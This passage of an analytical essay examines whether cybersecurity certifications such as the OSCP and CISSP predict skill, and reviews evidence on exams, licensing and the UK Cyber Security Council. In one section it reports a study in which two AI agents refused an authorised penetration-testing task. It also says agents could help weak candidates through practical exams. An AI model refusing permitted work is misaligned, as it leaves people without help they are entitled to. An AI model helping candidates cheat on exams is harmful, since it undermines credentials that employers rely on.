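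CREST's structure made that trust harder to earn. Its members are the firms whose staff take its exams, and the chair of its British branch was a director of NCC Group. The chair stood aside from the investigation, but the panel that made recommendations consisted of people the member firms had elected. CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate" and pointed out that all members pay the same fee, whatever their size, to avoid conflicts of interest. Brian Honan, the founder of a security consultancy, thought the industry lacked ways to hold individuals, firms and certification bodies to account. SANS, which runs competing exams, suggested that outside bodies should accredit and regularly audit certification issuers. An audit might catch an issuer that handles exam material carelessly, but it would be less likely to catch a candidate who writes down the questions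 afterwards.

### Ten professionals on one network

Keeping questions secret protects an exam's validity only if the exam was valid to begin with. Checking this requires comparing credentials with real work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) was designed to compare people with AI, but it also lists each person's certifications and score.

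Researchers recruited ten professionals through word of mouth, professional organisations and online communities, and paid each $2,000. Participants had four days of access to a large university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines, and agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to check the reports and fix the problems. Together, the participants found 49 different valid weaknesses. Two of these appeared in most participants' reports, while most of the others appeared in only one or two.

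Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, 1 to 10 for how hard it was to detect, and 1 to 10 for how hard it was to exploit. Testers who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it lost points equal to a fifth of the exploitation rating instead of gaining the full rating. A critical weakness rated 3 on both difficulty scales was therefore worth 14 points (8 + 3 + 3) to a tester who exploited it and 10.4 (8 + 3 − 0.6) to one who only confirmed it.

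| Participant | Certifications | Severity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | OSCP and seven others from OffSec | 44 | 111.4 |
| P2 | CRTO and four from GIAC | 45 | 90.0 |
| P4 | CRTO, four from GIAC and two from CompTIA | 64 | 85.8 |
| P5 | OSCP and two from Hack The Box | 41 | 68.4 |
| P3 | OSCP | 39 | 65.0 |
| P8 | CRTO | 29 | 53.0 |
| P9 | One from OffSec (not the OSCP) and one from Amazon Web Services | 24 | 48.0 |
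| P10 | CRTO | 26 | 39.0 |
| P6 | OSCP | 18 | 26.4 |
| P7 | OSCP and one from CompTIA | 13 | 25.4 |

CRTO stands for Certified Red Team Operator, another practical credential. Hack The Box is a company that offers hacking practice and exams.

The five OSCP holders included the highest scorer and the two lowest. They averaged 59.3 points, and the other five averaged 63.2. P1, the highest scorer, had done a lot of preparatory work on the network before the test began. Without P1, the OSCP holders' average drops to 46.3, so one person's head start strongly affects the comparison. The four remaining holders scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4. By this measure, two of them were more than twice as productive as the other two, and an employer relying on the certificate could have hired any of them.

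The OSCP may still be useful as a test of minimum skill. All ten participants, including the lowest scorers, found at least one critical weakness that gave them control of a system, which is consistent with OSCP holders meeting a minimum standard. The results do not show that the exam is the reason, because the study included no testers without a certification for comparison.

The number of certifications a person held tracked the scores better than any particular certification did. The four people with three or more took the top four places among the humans, which would happen by chance once in 210 times if the number were unrelated to performance. But a pattern noticed after the results are in deserves less confidence than one predicted beforehand, and people with many certifications may have more experience or employers more willing to pay for exams. Participants with public findings also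 scored higher. The four who had discovered serious flaws in applications with at least 500,000 users averaged 78.4, compared with 49.8 for the other six.

Lin and colleagues chose the participants after asking about their education, certifications and the flaws they had published. This probably removed weak testers, and among people who are all fairly good, even a valid exam will seem to predict little. Ten people were also too few for meaningful statistical tests.

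The score may not match what clients want either. Penetration testers normally give priority to weaknesses that are easy to exploit, because real attackers will use them, but Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded technical difficulty. If they had scored severity alone, P4 would have come first by a wide margin, and P1 would have dropped from first to third among the humans. There is no single agreed measure of "ability to do the work", which is a problem for anyone trying to validate an exam against it.

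The test also differed from a normal job. It was shorter than the usual one to two weeks, and the IT staff knew about it and let through some activity they would otherwise have blocked. Participants did not have to agree the scope with a client or explain the results to a board, tasks that many exams leave out too. The ranking comes from one engagement, so the same ten people might finish in a different order on another network.

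### From employer demand to competence

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues argue that market research supports certifications as "reliable competence indicators". They cite a Global Knowledge survey in which 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff added value, and 22% put that value at $30,000 or more a year. They also cite pay of $63,000 to $152,000 for OSCP holders, and a ranking that placed the OSCP sixth among the certifications employers most wanted.

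These figures show that employers value certifications, not that certified people are better at the work. Spence's model showed that employers can keep paying for a signal that carries no information, and some of the demand comes from rules such as the Defense Department's.

The individual figures have further problems. Global Knowledge sells IT training, so it benefits if managers think certified staff are worth more. The pay range comes from about 135 responses and includes no comparison with similar testers who lack the OSCP, so it doesn't show that holders earn more. Lin and colleagues also cite a shortage of nearly four million security workers, but a shortage would raise pay for capable people without certificates too. Their own test is much closer to the right kind of evidence, but it only partly supports the claim.

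### The AI agents' results

Lin and colleagues also entered AI agents in the test, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a system they had built to coordinate several agents at once. One version came second overall with 95.2 points, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other came seventh with 53.2. The researchers scored only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the time the professionals had.

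The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The study's summary mentions a cost of $18 an hour close to the second-place result, but the $18 version came seventh. Neither the $59 nor the $18 includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them, although the $60 also leaves out an employer's overheads.

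ARTEMIS made more false reports than most of the professionals. Its better version submitted 11 findings, nine of which were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. The other two each had one finding rejected, and one of those findings was a duplicate.

The six existing agents did worse. Three scored between 19.4 and 38.6, and the other three found nothing, two because they refused the task. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5, and so did two of the agents that scored lower, so the software around a model made a large difference. OpenAI helped fund the study, and four of its authors work at Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings understate what agents can do now.

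AI weakens practical exams as evidence of skill, as it does published flaws. An agent that can find critical weaknesses in a real network could presumably help a weak candidate through a 24-hour exam on a test network. As with a leak in the example of the 100 applicants, more of the less able would pass, but writing new exercises would not prevent it. Issuers could ban agents and watch candidates closely, but testers increasingly have such tools at work, so an exam without them may become less like the job. If issuers allow agents, they will have to test what the candidate adds, such as noticing when an agent reports a weakness that does not exist.

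## Did professionalisation improve security practice or narrow it?

Even a perfect exam would only identify people who are already good at security. Whether professionalisation improved practice is a wider question, and people who argue about it often mean different outcomes. Studying for an exam might make individuals more skilled, and a credential might improve their pay and careers. Certified staff might make an organisation harder to attack, and entry requirements might change the range of people in the field and the methods they use.

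Technicians' pay, their skill and their employers' security can each improve without the others. A technician who crams for the CISSP and then forgets the material may still get a pay rise, and a company with skilled technicians may remain insecure because it refuses to replace outdated servers. The TaoSecurity blog post *"Untrained" or Uncertified IT Workers Are Not the Primary Security Problem* (2010) called it a myth that security would improve if only IT staff were better trained and more professional.

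### What certification holders report

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* draws on a survey of 1,533 certification holders in six countries, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-seven per cent said that their vendor-neutral certifications, which are not tied to one company's products, had been very impactful in their careers, while 68% said this of hands-on experience and 52% of formal education. Seventy per cent said these certifications had expanded their knowledge, 67% that they had led to better pay, and 57% that they had helped them get their first job in the field.

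ISC2 is less clear about whether holders do better work. Its text says that 69% reported a better "ability to complete roles or projects", but the chart of the same answers says "compete for roles or projects". The chart is probably right, because people don't usually speak of completing a role. ISC2's web summary, *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications*, says that many respondents reported improvements in "job performance", but that is not among the ten benefits on the chart. Competing for a role is about getting work rather than doing it well.

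The survey's main problem is that everyone in it held a certification, and clearer wording would not have solved that. There was no uncertified group to compare them with, and holders cannot know how much they would have learned or earned without a certification. ISC2 acknowledges that the findings do not represent the wider workforce. Among respondents with jobs, 91% were managers.

Surveying current holders also leaves out many people who were disappointed and let their certification lapse. Suppose 1,000 people earn a certification and 600 of them find it useful. If a tenth of those 600 and half of the other 400 let it lapse, 540 satisfied holders and 200 dissatisfied ones remain. A survey of the remaining holders would find 73% satisfied, compared with 60% of everyone who earned the certification. People who have paid for exams and renewals also have a reason to believe the money was well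 spent, and ISC2 has a reason to publish their answers. Even so, only 47% strongly agreed that the benefits had justified the time and expense, and another 38% somewhat agreed.

### Skill at work

The Defense Department's staff had to get certified, so they are less likely than ISC2's respondents to be enthusiasts. Starland (2014), in *Analysis of Management vs. Technical Personnel Perceptions*, interviewed 15 technical staff and 15 managers at one of the department's West Coast sites. Starland had found no earlier scholarly research on whether the mandatory training worked, although the department had introduced it ten years before.

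Most people in both groups said the training had not improved the quality of their work. Nine managers and six technical staff said they already knew the material. Twelve of the technical staff complained that instructors taught to the test. But the few people who were new to security found the training useful, and some in each group valued the common vocabulary it gave them.

Both benefits are easy to underestimate when interviewing experienced staff. A minimum standard mainly helps people who would otherwise fall below it, so it can be useful even if veterans learn nothing from it. A shared vocabulary helps people work together, even if it doesn't make them more skilled. If an auditor and a network engineer mean the same thing by "incident", one can hand a problem to the other without a misunderstanding.

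Like ISC2's respondents, Starland's interviewees were judging themselves, and people forced to take an exam may resent it. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, measured performance instead. They gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate the severity of 30 software vulnerabilities from short written descriptions, using a standard scoring system, and compared the answers with the official ratings. Thirty-five participants were computing students with no security training, 19 were students with three or four years of it, and 19 were security professionals, typically with six years' experience.

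The security students and the professionals rated the vulnerabilities more accurately than the untrained students did, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. This is modest evidence that a body of security knowledge is worth teaching. The researchers did not compare people with and without certificates, so the study does not test certification. The untrained students also came from a different university, so training may not have been the only difference between the groups. Rating vulnerabilities from a description is also only a small part of security work.

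### Better candidates

The evidence that credentials help people get jobs is stronger than the evidence that they help people do those jobs. *Acknowledging Our Love-Hate Relationship With Security Certifications*, by the research firm Forrester, says certifications "don't make you a better practitioner; they make you a better candidate". Forrester analysed posts and comments by 200 security workers on LinkedIn and Twitter between November 2021 and July 2022. Fifty-three per cent were negative about certifications. Of those, 39% said theirs were not useful or did not apply to their current jobs, and 46% had abandoned them or planned to.

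Of the people who were positive or neutral, 22% said a certification had got them through screening and "in the door". That is only about 21 people, but it fits what employers say about using certifications as a filter. The first half of Forrester's conclusion has less support, because nobody measured how well the 200 people did their jobs. People also tend to post when they are pleased or annoyed, so the 53% may not reflect opinion across the field.

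Forrester recommended that employers list certifications as "preferred" instead of "required" and test applicants' skills directly. An applicant without contacts in the industry could then still use a certificate to get noticed, and an employer would be less likely to reject a capable person who lacked one.

### Do certified staff prevent breaches?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of certified staff on an organisation's breaches or audit results. The closest research measures executives' expertise or position rather than their certificates. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017. Firms whose chief executive had IT expertise reported fewer breaches, and so did firms with a chief information officer (CIO), the head of IT, in top management. The pattern held when the researchers compared firms that were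 similar in other measured ways.

By contrast, Istari's *The Impact of CIO Characteristics on Data Breaches*, a summary of an academic paper, reports that firms that publicly disclose having a CIO are more likely to suffer a breach, though the risk was lower if the CIO had past experience in technology. Large firms may be more likely both to have a CIO and to attract attackers. Competent staff may also detect breaches that a careless firm would miss, which would make the better firm look worse in counts of reported breaches.

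Breaches also lead firms to seek security staff. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) combined a public list of breaches with firms' online job advertisements. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that had a breach with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between firms and of trends that affect them all. After a breach, firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, and the effect was strongest three months after the breach was announced. Breaches of physical records, such as paper files, had no such effect.

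Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found a similar pattern among executives. Among about 1,500 large American firms, data breaches made a firm more likely to appoint a security chief to its top management, and so did similar appointments by other firms in the industry. A simple comparison could therefore find more security staff at firms with a history of breaches, even if those staff were preventing further ones.

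Firms also hired more lawyers and public relations staff after a breach. Bana and colleagues call this hiring relatively symbolic because it deals with the aftermath and not the cause. They compare symbolic security to an alarm company's sticker on a house, rather than an actual alarm. They count hiring security staff as substantive, but a firm could also hire certified people mainly for show. Eleven of the 15 managers in Starland's study said the mandatory training showed potential customers that they had a qualified workforce. Firms can benefit commercially from this whether or not the training makes their staff better at security.

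### Evidence from other occupations

Economists have better evidence on occupational licensing, partly because states introduced their laws at different times. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues studied laws requiring midwives to have a licence, which American states and municipalities adopted between 1900 and 1940. They looked at whether deaths fell in each place after its own law took effect. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%, and may have modestly reduced infant mortality. They call this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health.

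Licensing has done less for home improvement. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, used records from a large online platform where customers hire tradespeople. Customers paid more attention to a tradesperson's reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but they found no improvement in review ratings or in customers' willingness to use the platform again. These outcomes measure customer satisfaction, which can miss safety problems such as faulty wiring.

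*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimated how licensing affects workers and consumers in occupations that some states license more than others. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, but this offset only 80% of the rise in prices, leaving them worse off. Higher wages covered only 60% of what workers spent on the required training. On average, licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers got from the occupation by 12%.

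Security resembles midwifery in that clients often cannot judge the work and mistakes can do serious harm. But it would be harder to learn which security requirements work, because a breach can go unnoticed for years, whereas a maternal death is hard to miss. The comparison is also loose because these studies are about licences, and the law does not require security certifications. A voluntary credential excludes fewer people than a licence, so it should reduce competition less, but it also leaves more unqualified people in the market.

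### A false sense of security

The best-known attack on security certification came in 2010 from a commission set up by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The commission's report, *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, said the certification regime was "not merely inadequate" but created "a dangerously false sense of security". Its reasons were that people and employers were spending scarce resources on credentials that did not demonstrably improve their ability to deal with risks, and that the credentials focused on documenting compliance with policies and laws rather than on preventing or stopping attacks.

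Alan Paller of SANS agreed, but did not think the exams had been badly designed. He told Dark Reading that soft skills had been enough 25 years earlier, before governments and organised criminals took up hacking. He said someone could now comfortably pass the common exams without knowing how to take apart the malicious software used in a recent attack on Siemens equipment. SANS sold training and exams that were more technical, so it stood to gain if employers accepted this argument.

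The commission presented its charge as a consensus of its members, not as the result of a study. Its first reason was fair, in that issuers had not demonstrated an improvement, but that does not prove there was none. The second has some support, since Nautiyal and Rashid found much later that human, organisational and regulatory subjects make up the largest share of the CISSP. But an exam for managers creates a false sense of security only if employers take it as proof of technical skill.

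The commission criticised existing certifications but wanted tougher ones that included a supervised practical test. It compared security to nineteenth-century medicine, which had many self-taught practitioners, only some of them competent. In a mailing-list post titled *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency*, Zalewski (2010) found it bizarre to criticise certifications and then propose a federal one. Dan Geer, a member of the commission, replied that he disliked certification but thought it was coming anyway, because demand for experts exceeded supply and this drew in charlatans (Geer, 2010). Zalewski suspected that charlatans were no more common than before.

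ISC2 responded with a survey of 700 security professionals, as Kubota reported for Federal News Radio. Sixty-nine per cent said a government-run board of examiners would not close the gap between certifications and the skills employers needed. ISC2's director argued for building on existing certifications, which included ISC2's own. The survey measured opposition to one remedy but did not test whether the commission was right about the problem.

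A better defence is that the exams were already changing. Wagner and Olechnowicz (2011), in *Training and Educating the DoD Cybersecurity Workforce*, wrote that major issuers had revised their courses and questions so that candidates had to apply knowledge from several subjects instead of memorising answers. They worked for the research institute that had pressed for these changes, so they were reporting the success of their employer's own efforts. If they were right, the Defense Department's rule, which covered more than 100,000 people, had made exams more demanding as well as more common.

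Nine years after the original report, CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Workforce Gap* still found that technical skills were the hardest to hire. It said employers did not want "more compliance officers or cybersecurity policy planners", and it extended the complaint from certifications to degrees. Most NSA-designated universities did not have to teach low-level programming, which people use to find and exploit many vulnerabilities. The NSA had created a more technical designation in 2012 because graduates lacked the expertise it needed.

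British employers have since reported difficulty recruiting in the subjects that the commission thought credentials overemphasised. In a 2025 government survey cited by Warwick CIM, the specialisms that businesses most often found hard to recruit for were audit and assurance, governance and risk management, and security management. The two countries' needs may differ, or regulation may have created more compliance work since 2019.

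### Do credentials make people think alike?

Some practitioners think certification has made the field shallower. One respondent to Warwick CIM's survey complained that employers hire people who have taken a week-long course over people with proven experience. The respondent said this led to "very shallow group think" and rote answers from staff who could not reason from first principles. An interviewee in James and Callen (2018), *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter*, recalled that people in the late 1990s and early 2000s talked about "paper certs", because candidates would "just go and memorize a bunch of stuff". Neither study can show how common the problem is, and James and Callen interviewed only 12 people, all from one researcher's professional network.

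Another of Warwick CIM's respondents called certifications "a nice way to ensure a known baseline of competency" but said they could also lead to more gatekeeping. A baseline requires some uniformity. An employer wants every security manager to know that backups need testing, and an ability to reason from first principles doesn't make up for forgetting it.

Uniformity does harm when it leads people to look for problems in the same way. Warwick CIM quote the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people who look for different things collectively see more than any one would alone. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses and each of two testers finds 10. If their methods are unrelated, they can expect to find 15 between them, because the second tester will find about half of what the first missed. If they learned the same routine from the same course, they may find the same 10.

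The little direct evidence available does not suggest that certified testers have become interchangeable. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, the ten certified professionals mostly found different weaknesses. But most of them held practical credentials, which may encourage more independence than a multiple-choice exam does. Uncertified testers might also have differed even more.

### Ethnic diversity in senior British roles

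Professionalisation may also have narrowed the range of people in the field. The share of senior UK cyber security staff from ethnic minorities fell from 15% in 2021 to 8% in 2025, according to government surveys cited by Warwick CIM. Britain was setting up its professional body and chartered titles during the same period, which raises the possibility that credentials caused the fall.

The chartered titles are unlikely to have pushed many people out of senior jobs, because few people held them and few employers asked for them. The UK Cyber Security Council did not recognise its first chartered professionals until October 2023. When Warwick CIM wrote, only six of the council's 15 specialisms were available and uptake was modest. One chartered respondent said there was "absolutely no business or professional benefit" in holding any of the council's certifications.

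Older certifications such as the CISSP had more influence over hiring, but employers were already using them in 2021. They could explain the fall only if employers began requiring them more often for senior posts, or if minority candidates became less likely to hold them. The surveys don't show whether either happened. Discrimination is another possible cause. Earlier research by the National Cyber Security Centre and KPMG found that ethnic minorities made up roughly the same share of the whole profession as of the population, but were more likely to have faced discrimination at work.

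Part of the fall may also be due to chance, depending on how many senior people each survey reached. If each survey had reached 100 of them, a gap of at least seven points would appear about one time in eight even if nothing had changed. If each had reached 400, it would appear only about one time in 500.

The effects chartered titles could have in future are more worrying. In Warwick CIM's small survey, white respondents on average rated themselves a better match for every council specialism than other respondents did. They may have rated themselves more generously, or had more opportunities to gain the experience. Warwick CIM also say the definitions may favour the kinds of expertise some groups are more likely to have. If so, wider use of the titles would put other groups at a disadvantage even if every assessor applied the rules fairly.

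Credentials can also help people whom employers would otherwise overlook. *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025) studied American licences that people with certain criminal records cannot get. Black men gained the largest pay premium from these licences, particularly at small businesses and in states that restrict when employers can ask about criminal records. An employer who cannot see an applicant's record may wrongly assume that a Black man is more likely to have one, and the licence corrects that assumption. Blair and Chung found that licensing reduced the racial pay gap in these settings.

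Xia (2020), in *Barrier to Entry or Signal of Quality?*, studied dental assistants from minority groups and concluded that licensing reduces this kind of discrimination if the licence reveals something about the holder's productivity. A security certification could do the same for a capable applicant who went to an unknown university and has no friends in the industry, if it were hard enough to demonstrate ability and cheap enough for that applicant to take. The CISSP's experience requirement rules it out for beginners, but an inexpensive entry-level exam could help them.

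### A study that could settle the matter

A randomised trial could test whether certification itself makes a difference. Researchers might recruit 510 clinics, local councils and other organisations that have only one or two security staff, and randomly divide them into three groups of 170. Security staff in the first group would study for a certification and take the exam. Those in the second would spend the same time and money on practical exercises, without earning a credential. The third group would carry on as before and get its choice of training two years later. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether certification helps, and comparing it with the second would test the CSIS commission's complaint that the money could do more good elsewhere.

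To measure skill, the researchers would give all the staff the same tasks on a test network before and after the training. The markers would not know which group anyone was in. The analysis would keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who failed the exam, because excluding them would make the certified group look better simply by removing its weakest members.

Serious breaches are too rare to be a good measure of the organisations' security. If 5% of organisations had one each year and certification cut this to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. If the trial used simulated attacks instead, and untrained organisations detected 50% of them while certified ones detected 65%, about 170 organisations in each group would be enough. The testers carrying out the attacks should not know which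 group an organisation is in either.

The same trial could show whether certification narrows people's methods. The researchers would pair staff from the same group and have the two partners search the same network separately. If certification makes people think alike, certified partners will find more weaknesses in common and fewer different ones in total.

Studying who gets into the field would require a second experiment. Employers would randomly vary whether their job advertisements required a certification, listed one as preferred or asked applicants to take a skills test instead. Researchers would record the backgrounds of applicants and hires, and how well the hires performed a year later. With enough senior vacancies in Britain, this could show whether certification requirements reduce ethnic diversity in those jobs or help candidates who lack contacts.

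The effect on pay is easier to study, because issuers already hold the exam results. Candidates who barely pass and those who barely fail have almost the same ability and preparation. If those who barely passed soon earn noticeably more, the credential is the likely reason. Many of those who fail will try again, so researchers would have to group candidates by their first score.

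## Should security be a licensed or chartered profession?

Governments have had to decide how far to professionalise security without trial results to guide them. In 2013 a committee of American experts advised against treating the whole field as a profession. Britain went further and created a national council with a royal charter, which now awards security staff titles similar to those of engineers.

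The US National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) concluded that security is too broad to be one profession, because the field includes investigators, managers, engineers and IT support staff for whom security is one duty among many. A single set of requirements would not suit them all, and separate requirements for every job role would divide the field too finely. The report therefore recommended considering professionalization one occupation at a time.

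It said that governments and others should professionalise an occupation only if it is well defined, has shown deficiencies and would gain more than it lost. The signs of a well-defined occupation are a stable core of knowledge, clear boundaries, a career ladder and agreed ethical standards, although it need not have all four. The deficiencies might be poor skills, doubts about who is a legitimate practitioner or a lack of accountability. The proposed measure has to remedy the deficiency found. An exam in network security, for example, would not stop penetration testers from misusing what they find.

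A National Academies committee thought it was too early to license security work in general. It found that fields that license engineers have highly reliable methods and that security did not, so a licensing board would have had trouble saying what a competent engineer must do to make a system secure. The committee suggested encouraging credentials instead of requiring them, so that employers could raise standards without losing workers they badly needed.

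### Three trade-offs

A credential can attract people to a field by showing them a career path, but its cost can also keep people out. Requiring one can drive out people who already do the work, such as IT staff who drifted into security and do not want to sit an exam. The effect on output depends on who leaves as well as how many. Suppose an organisation has 100 equally productive security staff, and a new requirement makes those who stay 10% more productive but causes 15 people to leave. Output falls from 100 to 93.5. If those 15 had each done only half as much as their colleagues, output would have risen slightly, from 92.5 to 93.5.

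Credentials also give employers information, but can make them too certain about who is best. The committee was particularly worried about this in security because some of the most effective workers were self-taught. Organisations without security experts have the most use for credentials, but they are also the least able to notice when a credential is misleading.

The last trade-off is between setting a standard and keeping skills current. A committee may take so long to agree on a standard that it is out of date when it appears, and people who have met it may stop learning. The National Academies recommended testing fundamentals, dividing the field into narrower specialities, updating content faster and making people recertify. These remedies can conflict. A test of fundamentals goes out of date slowly, but it is a weaker measure of whether someone can handle current attacks.

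The committee identified only two drawbacks to codes of ethics. A narrowly written code might forbid work that government hackers do lawfully, and it might exclude people who once broke computer security laws but could now be useful defenders.

### The exception for digital forensics

The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalising only one occupation, digital forensics for use in court. Law and procedure define the work fairly narrowly, so the knowledge it requires is narrow too. Certifying examiners, and recertifying them as accepted techniques changed, was also an obvious way to professionalise the occupation.

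Obsolescence is a less serious problem in court work. A penetration tester may do better with a method that defenders have never seen, but a forensic examiner who uses an unfamiliar method gives the opposing lawyer something to attack. Keeping to agreed techniques is therefore part of doing the examiner's job well. This does not apply to an examiner investigating a hacked laptop for a company that has no plans to sue anyone. Even for court work, not everyone favoured certification, and one of the two federal organisations described earlier discouraged its experts from getting it.

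### The case against waiting

A co-author of the 2010 CSIS report responded to the committee's conclusion with "surprise (and dismay)" in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014). The co-author wrote that tens of thousands of people claimed to be competent in security and that employers could not easily judge them. The co-author also argued that someone could have made the committee's argument about medicine in the early twentieth century, and that waiting for security to stabilise was dangerous while attacks continued.

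The medical comparison has some support. The American midwife licensing laws described earlier reduced maternal deaths while medicine was changing quickly, so entry requirements can help even before a field is mature.

But the people who write those requirements do need to know what safer practice looks like. The co-author thought security experts already knew this, and cited evidence that a list of 20 basic controls could greatly reduce an organisation's risk. If so, an exam could check whether candidates know how to apply them. The committee doubted that security methods were reliable enough to support a licence. The two sides disagreed less about what to do next. The reply called for more rigorous credentials and advised high-risk organisations to hire people with proven practical experience, but did not ask for a law barring everyone else from the work. Three of its five suggestions were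 about better ways to build and maintain systems, which an organisation could adopt without changing any credential.

### From listed advisers to chartered professionals

For many years, British officials kept a list of private consultants who could advise the government on security. According to *The memoirs of an old consultant*, published by the Institution of Analysts and Programmers, joining once took only a fee, a week of presentations and an employer's word that the applicant had worked in security for more than three years. People complained that the consultants' skills varied widely. Officials began requiring a dissertation around 2006 and, a few years later, introduced a certification scheme that assessed how people had applied their skills at work.

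The government eventually closed the list. The consultant regretted this because advisers on the list had answered to the government, and afterwards they answered to companies that might earn more by correcting a bad design later. The certification scheme continued under the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). By 2021 three professional bodies ran it, and NCSC (2021) thought it unlikely that one person could show specialist skill in more than one area. That fits the American committee's view that security is several occupations.

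In 2018 the government proposed a UK Cyber Security Council because it thought that existing credentials left out some kinds of expertise and that employers could not tell which credentials were equivalent. The consortium that won the contract to design the council included ISC2, ISACA, CompTIA and CREST, all of which sold their own exams. The council launched in 2021 and took over the NCSC's certification scheme in 2022. It closed the scheme to new applicants in 2023, and the last certifications issued under the scheme expire in December 2026.

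The council awards four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. It recognises 15 specialisms, such as incident response and security testing, and sets requirements for each under a common standard of competence and ethics. Other organisations do most of the assessing under licence. The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Registration* lists three specialisms that the scheme assesses and three that the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec) assesses.

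Dividing the field into specialisms partly answers the American objection that security is too broad, but the boundaries are still unsettled. Warwick CIM note that the council inherited some specialisms from the NCSC and wrote others from scratch, so their requirements differ in style and extent. In a 2025 government survey, 16% of businesses said they had trouble filling security vacancies that did not fit any of the 15 specialisms.

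The British case is also weaker on whether titles would remedy the skills gap. In *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap*, Henneker, the council's chief operating officer, cites government research estimating that half of British businesses lack basic security skills and a third lack more advanced ones. Awarding a title to someone who already has those skills does not add to the supply. Henneker argues more convincingly that many employers do not know what a good candidate looks like. A title could help with that, provided assessors can tell good candidates from poor ones and employers know what the title means.

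### A thousand people on the register

Just over 100 people from the pilot schemes were on the register when the council announced its first chartered professionals, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The council added 231 people in the year to March 2024 and 386 in the year after. The register had reached 1,000 people by the end of 2025, and eight of the 15 specialisms were open early in 2026. It is small even compared with a single British professional body, CIISec, which represents more than 8,000 people.

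The titles could still catch on despite the early numbers, since the CISSP also took years to do so. But when the CISSP was new, employers had few other security credentials to choose from. The council has to persuade employers who already know the CISSP to ask for its own titles.

Government money and pilot schemes account for much of the growth in the UK Cyber Security Council's register. The Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) says that most registrants came through pilots, the route for assessors or government-funded schemes, and that few came any other way. Two government funds supported 306 people. If all of them joined the register that year, they made up 79% of the 386 new entrants.

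The trustees also admit that growth was slower than they had forecast. They attribute this to a shortage of assessors at the licensed bodies, which limited how many applications those bodies could process. Some people who wanted a title may therefore have had to wait. There were also concerns about the quality of the assessors and assessments, and the council planned a full review. Doubts about quality are more damaging than the shortage, because a title that assessors award inconsistently is a poor signal even if every employer recognises it.

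The council has a strong financial interest in growth. A government grant supplied most of its £1.5 million income in the year to March 2025, while professional titles brought in about £223,000. The grant will shrink over the following three years. In March 2026 the auditor warned that a "material uncertainty" over whether commercial income would grow as forecast could cast significant doubt on the council's ability to continue. The trustees expected the council to be able to pay its debts for at least another year.

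One response has been to seek applicants at the start of their careers. In April 2026 the council opened the Associate title to general applicants (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). It assesses some of these applicants itself, so it depends less on the licensed bodies' assessors. Beginners have little else to show an employer, so they may gain more from a title than a consultant with 20 years of satisfied clients would.

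### What practitioners think of the titles

British practitioners were lukewarm about professionalisation before the council existed. *The professionalisation of information security* (Reece and Stahl, 2015) found that they disagreed over how much further it should go, were wary of licensing, and rejected an elitist, exclusive profession. The government hoped that professional status would attract newcomers, but people already in the field did not consider that status very important. The field also had no single idea of what a professional should be, because some managers put business and people first while other practitioners concentrated on technical measures. Reece and Stahl concluded that the government's push for professionalisation might be premature.

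Under closure theory, we would expect existing practitioners to be more enthusiastic. Perhaps they did not expect to gain from a monopoly, or feared being excluded from it. Many had entered without the qualifications that a new profession might demand. The study was qualitative, so it can show which views practitioners held but not how common each one was.

Opinion was still divided when Warwick CIM asked practitioners about professionalisation a decade later. Of the ten comments that referred directly to chartered status, five were generally positive and five were negative or mixed. One person just starting out said it gave them a clear path and a long-term goal. Another wanted chartered status for penetration testers in particular, because clients have to trust them so much, and thought it should reflect experience in a specific kind of work. Others supported it provided that it was properly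 regulated or that the field kept its present range of expertise.

The critics included the chartered practitioner quoted earlier, who saw no benefit in the council's titles. They said that government buyers nearly always preferred a low price to technical competence, and that private companies generally did not care what certifications their contractors held. Another critic doubted that Britain valued chartered status and did not know how to change that. A third worried about people whose work connects technical and risk specialists but who fit neither category.

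Ten comments are too few to establish what the profession thinks, but they suggest that people judge the title partly by what it would do for them. The newcomer valued it as a guide to what to learn, which is useful even if no employer asks for the title. The chartered practitioner had already learned the material and needed buyers to value the title.

### When the buyer insists

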